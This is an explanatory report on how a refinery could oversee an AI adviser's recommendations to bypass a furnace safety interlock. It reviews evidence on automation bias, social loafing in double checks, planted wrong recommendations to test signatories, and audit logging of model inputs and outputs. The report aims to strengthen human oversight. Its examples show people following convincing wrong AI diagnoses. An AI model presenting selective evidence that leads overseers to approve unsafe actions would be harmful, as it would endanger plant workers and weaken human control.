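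The partner in a double check can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad solder. About half worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm called Panda had already inspected the boards and marked the defects, but the researchers had placed the marks themselves. The marks covered every defect for the first three-quarters of the roughly 90-minute session and then omitted five.

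Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3, so they missed about 15% and 34% respectively. Setting a + (1 − a)p equal to 34%, with p at 15%, gives a degree of dependence of about 22%, between THERP's moderate and high levels. This estimate is very rough because each group had only about 20 students, with five defects each to find, but it is based on observed misses.

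The two groups spent similar amounts of time searching, uncovered similar areas of the boards, and rated their own effort about equally. The researchers suspect that the students working after the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a plant can't tell that an engineer has checked properly just because the engineer kept the fuel-use chart open for a minute.

### An experiment in which two checkers did much better than one

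Cymek's 2024 experiments are the best counter-evidence from the same laboratory, because participants did not appear to loaf. They searched noisy images resembling mammograms for a rotated letter E and ignored the letter F. They had no other task, and only one image in ten contained a target. In the blinded experiment, with 60 people, those working alone found 3.58 of the nine targets in each block of images. Pairs found 6.38, or 71%, compared with the 65% expected from two people searching independently.

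In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, though the difference from those working alone was not significant. When the marks stopped in the final quarter, pairs found 6.06 of nine targets and people working alone found 3.21, so here the second person nearly doubled detections even without blinding.

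Cymek suggests that loafing was weaker because nobody had competing tasks. The difficulty of the search probably contributed too. When one person finds only 40% of the targets, a second has many left to find. Even if loafing made each person find a quarter fewer targets, two independent searchers would still find 51% between them. For people who start at 90%, the same loss would leave two searchers finding about 89%, which is no better than one person working alone.

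The partner left out some marks but never made a wrong one, so a second inspector who kept searching could find what the partner had overlooked without having to reject anything the partner had asserted. A bypass decision is different because, to catch an error, the engineer who reads "transmitter drifting" over the supervisor's signature has to reject that explanation.

Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone. If either signatory can stop a bypass, the equivalent error is refusing one when the transmitter really has drifted, which can cause an unnecessary and expensive shutdown.

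Studies of real mammograms give less clear results than the simulation. Cymek reports that some studies found slightly more cancers when two radiologists read each image, while others found no difference. In a Dutch screening programme, radiologists detected marginally more cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's result, but they also raised slightly more false alarms.

### Double-checks in hospitals and at a nuclear site

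Most field evidence comes from hospitals, because nurses routinely double-check medicines and researchers can watch them. A check is independent if the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order before hearing the first nurse's answer. It is primed if the first nurse's words or behaviour influence what the second expects to find, such as when the first reads out the dose and asks for agreement.

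In a study published in 2021, Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports that the nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Most were primed, and these did not significantly reduce errors. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) also reports that Westbrook's team found no significant association between double-checking and medication errors where the check was mandatory.

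This is strong evidence against assuming that a primed check works, but it reveals very little about independent checks, because the nurses hardly ever did one. An earlier systematic review had the same limitation. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that the review found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, and that most of the comparisons had not established whether the checks were independent.

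That paper's own data favour double-checking. Staff had double-checked 260 prescriptions, 11 of which had omitted doses, and the paper reports a 30% reduction in risk. The finding is observational, and a missed dose may be easier to spot than a wrong one.

A survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Yet units with no such check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. If the second check made the difference, the units without it should have done worst. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because units that limit their checks may differ in other ways, or may report more of their errors.

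*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's wards, helps explain why second checks stop being independent. Policy required two registered nurses to sign, but wards often lacked the time or staff for two separate checks, and a primed check satisfied the policy. Some nurses also thought the repetition pointless when they knew the patient and the medicine. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An engineer approving the fourth bypass of the same transmitter in a month could reason the same way.

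People can also sign for a check without completing every item it covers. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. The most common was checking the dose, which only 48% did.

Evidence from industry is thinner but shows similar habits. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) reviewed checks at a British nuclear site and found that two-person checks had become superficial and routine. Staff relied on somebody else to spot errors, and people checking a superior's work might not raise concerns. Operators also began to take other safety checks less seriously, including independent verification. Watson and Sides, who work for a consultancy, looked for published evidence that the nuclear industry's checking methods are as reliable as they are required to be and found none.

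Watching a colleague work can bias a checker even if the colleague says nothing. DOE guidance gives the example of a verifier who sees an operator read the procedure, check the label and operate the component. The verifier will naturally assume that the operation was correct, although the operator may have misread the label or the procedure. Independent verification avoids this because the verifier does not watch the operator.

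### From students to signatories

The Berlin experiments may understate loafing at work. Participants knew that researchers were studying them, which tends to make people try harder, and the sessions lasted between 48 and about 90 minutes. Onnasch says in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) that motivation tends to drop much more on longer shifts of routine work with little monitoring or feedback. Cymek says in the same article that the researchers need to test skilled workers in real workplaces.

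Other differences could mean that the experiments underestimate how many errors a second check catches in a plant. An instrument engineer who misses a clogged strainer may have to answer for a fire, so they may check more carefully than a student looking for scratches on a picture of a circuit board, where a miss harms nobody. Both people in the experiments also had the same task and similar skills. The supervisor and the engineer know different things about the furnace, so they may be less likely to miss the same errors than two students searching the same image.

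None of this gives a plant a value of *a* for its calculations. The plant could estimate one with a method from airport security, where software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. It would send its signatories test requests with a wrong diagnosis, and make sure that none could lead to a real bypass.

Suppose supervisors approve 20 of 200 such requests, and engineers who see those approvals then approve 5 of the 20, or 25%. Suppose engineers who see no earlier answer approve 10% of similar requests. The degree of dependence is then (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 17%, a little above THERP's moderate level. Five approvals are too few for a firm estimate, and a single plant might need years to collect more. The exercise would still show which wrong diagnoses the plant's engineers accept, and staff who know that some requests are tests would have a reason to read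 all of them carefully.

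## What changes when both signatories see the same AI advice

When the supervisor and the engineer both read the AI adviser's diagnosis of a drifting transmitter, a wrong diagnosis can mislead them both, even if neither relies on the other. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss problems the system fails to report. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's meaningful control of an AI system.

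Suppose the AI adviser's summary shows 16 hours of flow readings and a list of past transmitter faults. Both signatories then judge the diagnosis on evidence that the AI adviser selected. If the summary leaves out fuel use, neither will learn from it that the burners are using 24% less fuel. Once they read "probable transmitter drift", they only have to decide whether drift is plausible, which it nearly always is, instead of thinking of what could cause the falling reading. If the summary also leaves out the strainer, nothing on the page will show the omission.

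If the supervisor and the engineer separately ask a language model the same question, an error in one answer is likely to be in the other, because both come from the same model and data. The two answers will be worded differently, though, which can make them feel like two opinions.

### How many wrong bypasses get through

Suppose the AI adviser recommends 1,000 bypasses, 20 of them wrongly, and each signatory alone would miss 30% of the wrong ones. With a single signatory, 6 wrong bypasses go ahead. With two signatories whose misses are independent, 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8 go ahead. If the second signatory misses 80% of the wrong bypasses the first missed, 20 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 4.8 go ahead, so the second signatory stops only 1.2 instead of 4.2.

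A second person who misses 80% of a colleague's misses sounds careless. But two diligent people who never speak to each other can come close to that figure, because some wrong recommendations are more convincing than others. Suppose 5 of the 20 look so much like real drift that each person misses them 90% of the time, and the other 15 have a flaw that each person misses only 10% of the time. Each person still misses 30% on average. The number that get past both is

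5 × 0.9² + 15 × 0.1² = 4.2

so the second person misses 70% of what the first missed. In general, if the chance of missing an error varies between recommendations with mean p and variance v, the chance that two people both miss it is p² + v. Here v is 0.12, which is larger than p².

If the signatories use different evidence, the number of errors they both miss can fall to the figure for independent checks or below it. Suppose the engineer uses a separate flow measurement that exposes most of the convincing errors. The engineer now misses 10% of those and about 37% of the rest, still 30% on average. Of the 5 convincing errors and 15 others, about 1.0 get past both signatories (5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.1 × 0.37).

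| Who checks | Wrong bypasses per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|
| One signatory | 6 |
| Two, where the second misses 80% of what the first missed | 4.8 |
| Two who never confer but are fooled by the same evidence | 4.2 |
| Two whose misses are independent | 1.8 |
| Two, where the second is strongest on the errors that fool the first | 1.0 |

All of these inputs are invented, but experiments suggest that a miss rate of 30% is realistic.

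### Following a wrong diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the experiment closest to the transmitter example. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves could stick, leak or block and sensors could fail. An automated aid diagnosed each fault for 42 of the students, and the other 14 worked without one. The researchers warned the students with the aid that it was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one incorrectly.

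Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 without it misdiagnosed the same fault. Some versions of the aid also recommended an action, or carried it out once the student agreed, but this made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace.

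A second experiment tested what 88 students had taken in. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted it. Five of them had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the diagnosis implied, when the reading had been much lower. An engineer who says after a fire that the fuel use looked normal could likewise be sincerely mistaken.

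A plant may still be better off with the AI adviser. In the first experiment, students with a correctly working aid diagnosed nearly 100% of faults, compared with about 91% for students without one. At the 91% rate, one person without an aid would make about 90 errors in 1,000 diagnoses. If an aid were wrong 20 times in 1,000 and its user followed the wrong advice 43% of the time, as these students did, about 9 of its errors would get through.

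If two unaided signatories have the moderate dependence described in the previous section, about 20 of the 90 errors get past both. If both see the AI adviser's advice and the second misses 80% of what the first missed, about 7 of the 9 errors get past both. Fewer errors get through with the AI adviser, but the second signatory catches only about 2, compared with about 70 without it.

### Two-person crews

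Skitka and Mosier began studying automation bias in aviation in the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks, some with an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew the instruments were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

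The next experiment, later published in an aviation psychology journal as *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), tested whether a second person would help. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, and both were responsible for monitoring. Across all groups, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions on average. A second crew member made no significant difference to either figure.

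If two people would each follow an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and their errors were independent, they would both follow about 1.8 of them. With 48 crews of each size, an improvement that large should have been easy to see. But the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and they could not press the buttons or block an instruction, whereas an engineer who signs second can refuse a bypass. The result is therefore better evidence against having a colleague look on than against requiring a second signature.

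A parallel NASA study found that automation bias remained a problem in crews of professional pilots. But Skitka points out that none of its pilots flew alone, so the study cannot show whether having a second pilot reduced the bias.

### Making people accountable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in another experiment that students made fewer errors of both kinds if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the finding in the previous section that people who expected individual feedback loafed less.

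Results from professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots used to highly automated aircraft to fly airline-type cockpit scenarios. Imposing accountability on the pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots may also already feel answerable for a flight, so a researcher's instruction would add little. The same could be true of an instrument engineer who has signed bypass forms for twenty years.

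### Advice from language models

The aids in these experiments gave short, fixed messages, whereas a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for doctors whose recommendations were all correct.

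This suggests that professional training, even with some training in AI, does not remove the problem. The experiment doesn't show that wrong advice is worse than no advice, because every doctor had the model's help. The doctors also worked from written cases, so they couldn't take another measurement, whereas an engineer at a furnace can. But the advice contained errors in half the cases, which should have made the doctors suspicious. Operators who see one wrong recommendation in fifty have much less reason to be on guard, so the experiment could understate the risk in a plant.

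### Recording a judgement before the advice appears

The engineer and the supervisor can each write down an answer before seeing the AI adviser's diagnosis, along with the most likely cause of the falling reading and how sure they are. The software has to enforce this order, because if a form only asks for an "initial view", people can fill it in after seeing the diagnosis.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. So the method makes people more independent of the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. Signatories who use it will refuse some sound bypasses, but for a safety interlock that is usually a better error than approving an unsafe one.

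The delay is modest when the furnace has four hours left, and the written answers are useful in themselves. If the supervisor writes "clogged strainer?" and then signs an authorisation that gives a drifting transmitter as the cause, the engineer can ask what changed.

### Hiding the advice from the second signatory

A stricter rule would keep the AI adviser's diagnosis and the supervisor's decision from the engineer until the engineer has reached a final answer. This would prevent the engineer from relying on either, but the engineer would also lose the AI adviser's help.

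We can estimate how many needless disputes hiding the advice from the engineer would cause by using the life-support experiment, where unaided students got about 9% of diagnoses wrong. An engineer with the same error rate would dispute about 88 of the 980 sound recommendations. If the engineer looks at the same trends as everyone else, hiding the advice might reduce the wrong bypasses from 4.8 to 4.2, or nearly 150 needless disputes for each one prevented. If the engineer also has different evidence and wrong bypasses fall to 1.8, there would be about 29 needless disputes for each one prevented. At half an hour per dispute, that is around 15 hours of argument, which most refineries should be willing to accept to stop one wrong bypass.

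A compromise is to show the engineer the data the AI adviser used but not its conclusion. The evidence for this is mixed. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with pilots in icing conditions, in which wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the type of icing. In their own experiment, students followed a wrong diagnosis about equally often with or without a recommended action. A plant would want to try withholding the diagnosis itself, which none of their aids did.

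### Giving the second signatory a different source of data

This measure comes out best in the calculation. It works only if the engineer checks a source that the AI adviser did not use and that would look different if the adviser were wrong. If the adviser has already compared the flow with the fuel use, looking at the same fuel chart adds little. A clamp-on ultrasonic meter, which measures flow from outside the pipe, would add a good deal if the pipe isn't too hot for it. So would the pressure drop across the strainer, which rises as the strainer clogs.

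People are more likely to skip these checks because they take effort. Participants in the life-support experiment opened about 98% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis needed only two, but completed about 91% of the steps when they also had to intervene in the system. The students whose aid would carry out the repair for them skipped the most. An engineer at home will find it easier to open another chart than to drive to the furnace. The bypass form can counter this by requiring the measured value, the instrument and the time instead of a tick beside "flow verified".

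The main cost is paying for the engineer's travel, or for a second person on the night shift who is competent to take the measurement. A plant that can't afford this for every bypass could do it only for faulty-sensor bypasses, where a wrong diagnosis does the most damage.

### Asking for the strongest reason against

The procedure could also require the AI adviser to state the best case against its own recommendation. This would take almost no extra work and might bring up the strainer. But the same model would write the objection from the same data, so it may well leave out the same things. If every recommendation comes with a paragraph of possible objections, signatories will soon stop reading it.

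Skitka's crew experiment gives some reason for doubt. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and it had no effect on their errors. Telling people in training that they must verify instructions didn't significantly help either. Explaining the two kinds of error people make with automated aids, and how to avoid them, did help. Participants with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, though they missed just as many unannounced events.

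A specific objection should therefore be more useful than a general warning. The form could ask the supervisor to name one other cause that would produce the same reading, and one observation that would rule it out. For the strainer, the observation might be "fuel use would be down by about a quarter", which the engineer could then check. This is an inference from the training result, and a plant would need to test it.

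### Planting wrong recommendations

Planting wrong recommendations among the AI adviser's real ones, which the previous section described as a way to measure dependence, can also make people more vigilant. In the second life-support experiment, half of the students saw the aid fail once at the start of their session. At the end, 2 of those 44 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before.

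The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even then, they kept checking thoroughly, opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. But the longest sessions lasted only about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether one bad recommendation still has an effect months later.

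A signatory who handles 50 recommendations a year, with 2% of them wrong, will meet about one real error a year and may never find out about it. Two planted errors a month would give that person far more practice and give the plant a rough estimate of their miss rate. Catching five planted errors in a row would be weak evidence of a low miss rate, because someone who misses 30% of wrong recommendations has a 17% chance of doing so. Catching twenty in a row would suggest, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 14%.

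Each planted test takes up a skilled person's time, possibly at night, and staff may resent the tests. The control system must block the bypass even if both people approve a test request. If the planted errors are cruder than the AI adviser's real ones, the results will overstate how well the signatories catch bad advice. The plant should model the errors on past misdiagnoses, including the convincing ones.

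*VITAL*, a framework for AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), similarly argues that companies should treat human review as a control and validate it along with the rest of the workflow. Planted errors are one of the few ways to validate human review of a bypass, because real errors are so rare.

### Watching approval times and override rates

A plant can monitor signatories with less effort by tracking how long they take and how often they override the AI adviser by rejecting its advice. An approval 40 seconds after the request arrives is a clear warning sign. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that people can take 10 minutes to notice, understand and correctly act on a critical situation. That figure applies to crises, so it is only a rough guide to how long a careful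 approval takes.

A short approval time can show that a signatory didn't check the AI's advice properly, but a long one is much weaker evidence that they did, as with the eleven students who opened every reading and still followed the aid. If managers set a ten-minute minimum, people can also leave the form open while they do something else.

Override rates are hard to interpret because wrong recommendations are rare. In the running example, a signatory who catches 70% of the errors and never rejects sound advice would override 1.4% of recommendations. The chance of that person going through 100 recommendations without an override is about 24%. For 300 recommendations, the chance falls to about 1.5%, so a manager who sees no overrides in that many has good reason to ask questions. At 50 recommendations a year, however, reaching 300 takes six years. Pooling the figures for a whole site is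 quicker but doesn't show which people are approving everything.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions. Approval times and override rates do not measure that directly, so they are best used to choose which approvals to examine in detail.

### An AI system as one of the two checkers

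A second person who sees the same evidence as the first adds little, so plant managers might consider replacing the engineer with a second AI system. It would be available at any hour, run the same checks every time, and be free of the social pressure to agree with a colleague. American drug manufacturers are already allowed to use automated equipment in place of one of the two people who add and verify an ingredient.

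Weighing an ingredient has a definite right answer, though, while a diagnosis depends on evidence that may be missing. If the checker is another copy of the AI adviser, it will repeat nearly all of the adviser's errors. A different company's model might repeat fewer, but if the developers trained both on plant histories full of drifting transmitters, both may overlook the strainer. Neither can detect that the pipework differs from the drawing unless somebody reports it. Using an AI checker would also leave one fewer person accountable for the decision.

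There's a better case for using an AI checker as a third check that can stop a bypass but not approve one. It could even be a short program instead of a learned model. The program would compute the expected flow from the fuel use and the oil's temperature rise, and block the bypass if the result is close to the suspect reading. If this stopped half of the wrong bypasses that would get past both people, it would cut them from 4.8 to 2.4.

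The signatories may then check less carefully. If the first signatory's miss rate doubled to 60%, the number would be back at 4.8 and the plant would have gained nothing. A change that large is conceivable, since students in the circuit-board experiment described earlier missed more than twice the share of defects when they believed a robot had already inspected the boards. Running the program only after both people have signed, and having it report only conflicts, could prevent some of this.

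### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that AI can safely reduce double-checking comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Images that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Women in the control group had the usual two readings without AI.

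In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported results for about 106,000 women. The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%. A follow-up in 2026 examined whether more cancers were missed with AI. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more frequent with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

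In MASAI, both readers of a high-risk image saw the same AI marks, and the programme as a whole found more cancers. This is strong evidence that shared AI advice need not make a pair of checkers worse. But the marks mostly showed radiologists where to look harder, so following them too readily would cause a false alarm. Advice to bypass an interlock reassures people instead, and following it too readily removes a safeguard. The closest equivalent in MASAI is a low score on an image that contains a cancer.

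A plant that copied the design would require a second signature only on bypasses where the AI adviser was unsure. In the running example, the adviser would probably be confident about the 5 convincing errors and unsure about the other 15. One person would then check the 5 and miss 4.5 of them, while two people would check the 15. If the second signatory uses the same evidence as the first, about 4.7 wrong bypasses get through, slightly more than the 4.2 with two signatures on everything. The design does much more harm if the second signatory has independent evidence, because the number then rises from 1.8 to about 5.

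The trial's researchers could also find out whether the AI system was right, because biopsies and follow-up gave them hundreds of confirmed cancers to count. A refinery might get a handful of wrong bypass recommendations in several years, and many would go unnoticed because the flow never fell far enough to matter. The refinery couldn't detect a small rise in missed errors before it had an accident.

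A plant can borrow from MASAI the idea of spending more time checking some decisions than others. It could sort bypasses by the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, using its existing hazard analysis instead of the AI adviser's confidence. A bypass of one of three flow transmitters might then need one signature, while a bypass of the furnace's only transmitter would need two people and a separate measurement of the flow.

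## What the decision log has to record

The decision log records, for one bypass, what information the AI adviser had, what each signatory saw and thought, what they approved, and what then happened to the interlock, with times and identities. If the furnace catches fire during the bypass, an investigator will want to know these things as well as how much oil was actually flowing. A plant can design the log by writing down the investigator's likely questions before any accident and checking that the log would answer each one.

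Most plants already record some of what the decision log needs. The control system stores sensor readings, the safety instrumented system records when each bypass starts and ends, and the bypass form carries two signatures. None of these records shows why the two signatories believed that oil was flowing.

### A complete entry for the furnace

The invented entry below continues the example of the falling flow reading, on a night when the transmitter really is drifting. The AI adviser has access to the flow readings and the maintenance history, but not the fuel data. For each field, the last column gives the question that an investigator could not answer without it.

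| Field | Entry | Question left open if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 02:00. Furnace A, low-flow interlock, only transmitter. Reading down 24% in 16 hours, cause unknown. Four hours requested. | Which interlock did people think they were discussing? |
| Plant state | 02:00. Flow reading 76 tonnes an hour, trip at 70. Fuel use 99% of its 10:00 value. Oil temperatures steady. Readings since 10:00 attached. | Was the oil really flowing? |
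| Supervisor's first judgement | 02:04, before the advice. "Probably the transmitter, could be the strainer." 60% sure. | Did the advice change the supervisor's mind? |
| Model and settings | Model name and dated version, vendor-hosted, sampling settings. Logged under the adviser's own identity. | Which system gave the advice, and has it changed since? |
| Input to the model | Standing instructions, prompt, flow readings to 02:05, text of six maintenance records with revision numbers. No fuel or strainer data. | Did the model lack the evidence, or have it and get the answer wrong? |
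| Output | 02:06. "Probable transmitter drift." Recommends a four-hour bypass with an operator at the second flow gauge. Full text attached. | What exactly did the AI adviser recommend? |
| Display | Supervisor: full reply on the control room screen, 02:06 to 02:11. Engineer: full reply on a tablet, 03:19 to 03:22. Images attached. | Could each person have seen the whole reply? |
| Supervisor's decision | 02:11. Approves. "Operators report no change of feed or pumps." 80% sure of drift. | Why did the first signatory approve? |
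| Engineer's first judgement | 03:18, before the advice. Enough oil is reaching the furnace. Clamp-on meter on the inlet pipe read 98 at 03:14. 95% sure. | Did the second signatory have separate evidence? |
| Refusal | 03:22. Engineer refuses, because the second gauge shares pipework with the suspect transmitter. | Did anyone object, and what came of it? |
| Revised approval | Operator to watch the clamp-on meter instead, and shut the fuel valve by hand below 75. Supervisor approves 03:26, engineer 03:27. | What did the two people finally agree to? |
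| Activation | 03:33. Operator in place, clamp-on meter reads 98. 03:35. SIS event record: furnace A low-flow input in bypass. Expires 07:35. | Did the bypass match the approval, and start after it? |
| Restoration | 05:02. Test signal registers as a trip condition at 70. 05:10. SIS event record: bypass off. 05:15. Engineer confirms that the new transmitter and clamp-on meter both read 98. | Was the interlock working the next time the plant needed it? |

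An investigator needs both the plant state and the model's input, because the two can differ. Here, the plant state includes fuel use but the model's input does not. If the diagnosis had been wrong, comparing them would show that the decisive evidence was available at the plant but never reached the AI adviser. With only the plant state on file, an investigator might conclude that the model had received the fuel data and misinterpreted it, and the plant's staff would then try to fix the wrong problem.

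The display field matters because the log can contain a full reply that nobody saw in full. If the engineer's phone had shown only the first two sentences, the engineer would not have seen a caveat in the fifth. In the Shell furnace explosion, a record of commands alone would show only that an engineer opened the wrong valve. An image of the screen, with its three labels that differed in one digit, is needed to understand the mistake. However, as the life-support experiment showed, an image can't prove that anyone took in what was on it.

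The supervisor went from 60% to 80% sure of the transmitter. One such change means little. A few hundred entries, though, would let the plant count how often people who first disagreed with the AI adviser later agreed with it, and how often they were right to change their minds, neither of which it could calculate from signatures alone.

Refusals are easy to lose from the log. If the software overwrites the form when the engineer sends it back, only the approvals at 03:26 and 03:27 survive, and nobody planning the next bypass of this transmitter will learn about the shared pipework. The log should also keep requests that people refused outright. Otherwise, a supervisor could ask a second engineer after the first refused, and the record would show only one request, approved by both signatories.

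Timestamps from different clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. If the SIS clock ran ten minutes slow, its record would put the activation at 03:25, before either of the final approvals, and both approvers would appear to have signed after the fact. The plant should synchronise its clocks and record any difference between them at each check.

### What guidance and standards ask for

The most relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The voluntary guidance advises plants to log the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps, so that investigators can later trace the system's decisions.

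CISA also wants the log to identify the AI system separately from people and ordinary machines. If the AI adviser drafts the risk assessment through the supervisor's account, the log will name the supervisor as the author of a sentence such as "the second gauge is independent", which the supervisor may have skimmed or never seen.

The agencies warn that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulators require one, because models often work opaquely. Any competent software team can store a prompt and a reply, but explaining why that prompt led to that reply is hard. The agencies call it an open question whether current tools for explaining models are good enough for industrial plants.

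The same document advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. A plant that uses one as an adviser can answer that people make the decisions. Whether they do in practice depends on what they did with the advice, and the recorded judgements will be the plant's best evidence of that. The plant's answer is hard to believe if every first judgement is blank and every approval follows the advice within a minute.

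ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, is close to completion. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN, gives the standard a 2026 number but still lists the German version as a project. The details below come from the 2025 draft, so anyone writing the standard into a contract should check the current text first.

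The ISO/IEC draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) bases the choice of which events to log on risk. An entry can contain a time, a source, an event type and data, and the draft's examples include a user overriding the system and a screenshot. Timestamps must be as accurate as the event requires, and entries should follow the order of events where feasible. The developer's documentation must specify what happens when logging fails, for instance because storage is full. In that case, the safe choice is to refuse to activate a bypass until the log works again, because the interlock stays active in the meantime.

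The draft helps much less with the human part of the decision. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps as information that logs must capture, along with times and the identities of components and users. An AI adviser that mistakes a clogged strainer for a drifting transmitter produces no error code, because the software ran without a fault.

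The EU AI Act is more specific in one case, remote biometric identification. VDE notes that the minimum log for these systems covers the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. The Act also requires two people to confirm each match, but the minimum log doesn't include what either person thought before seeing it.

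Some recent proposals for AI agents, which can use software tools as well as write text, come closer to a full record. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for security teams in banks. Each finding must include the documents retrieved, the tools called, a confidence score, the level of human review it needs and references to its evidence. In the paper's example, the system flags an email as a probable attempt to impersonate a client, with a confidence of 0.71 and links to the message and the alert that support the claim. Nobody has yet validated the design in production.

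If an AI adviser can query the plant's databases, the log should record its queries, including any that fail. Without a record of a failed query for strainer data, for example, a reviewer could not tell whether the adviser had tried to check the strainer or had left the strainer out of its analysis.

Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, another untested proposal, that an audit log can list every call a system made without recording which authority permitted it. A refinery log with this gap would name the engineer but not the rule that authorised them to sign for furnace A that night.

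### Why the same question may get a different answer

If the AI adviser is a language model, investigators often can't reproduce its advice after an accident by giving it the same input.

The first obstacle to reproducing the AI adviser's answer is deliberate randomness. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. CISA explains that developers do this so that the same input doesn't always produce the same response. Suppose the adviser diagnoses drift in 19 runs out of 20, on average, and a clogged strainer in the other. If the plant got the strainer answer, investigators who repeat the question 20 times have a 36% chance of never seeing it again (0.95²⁰).

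Setting the randomness to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, doesn't fully solve this. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent one request to an open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different replies (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then a few diverged.

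The variation came from the way servers process several requests together. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks. On a shared service, the AI adviser's exact wording at 02:06 could therefore depend on how many requests other customers were sending, which no plant can log.

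He's team rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the replies, and all 1,000 came out the same. The change slowed the model, and in one test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The delay would hardly matter for a bypass decision with four hours to spare, but the plant would need to run the model itself or find a vendor that offers the modified version.

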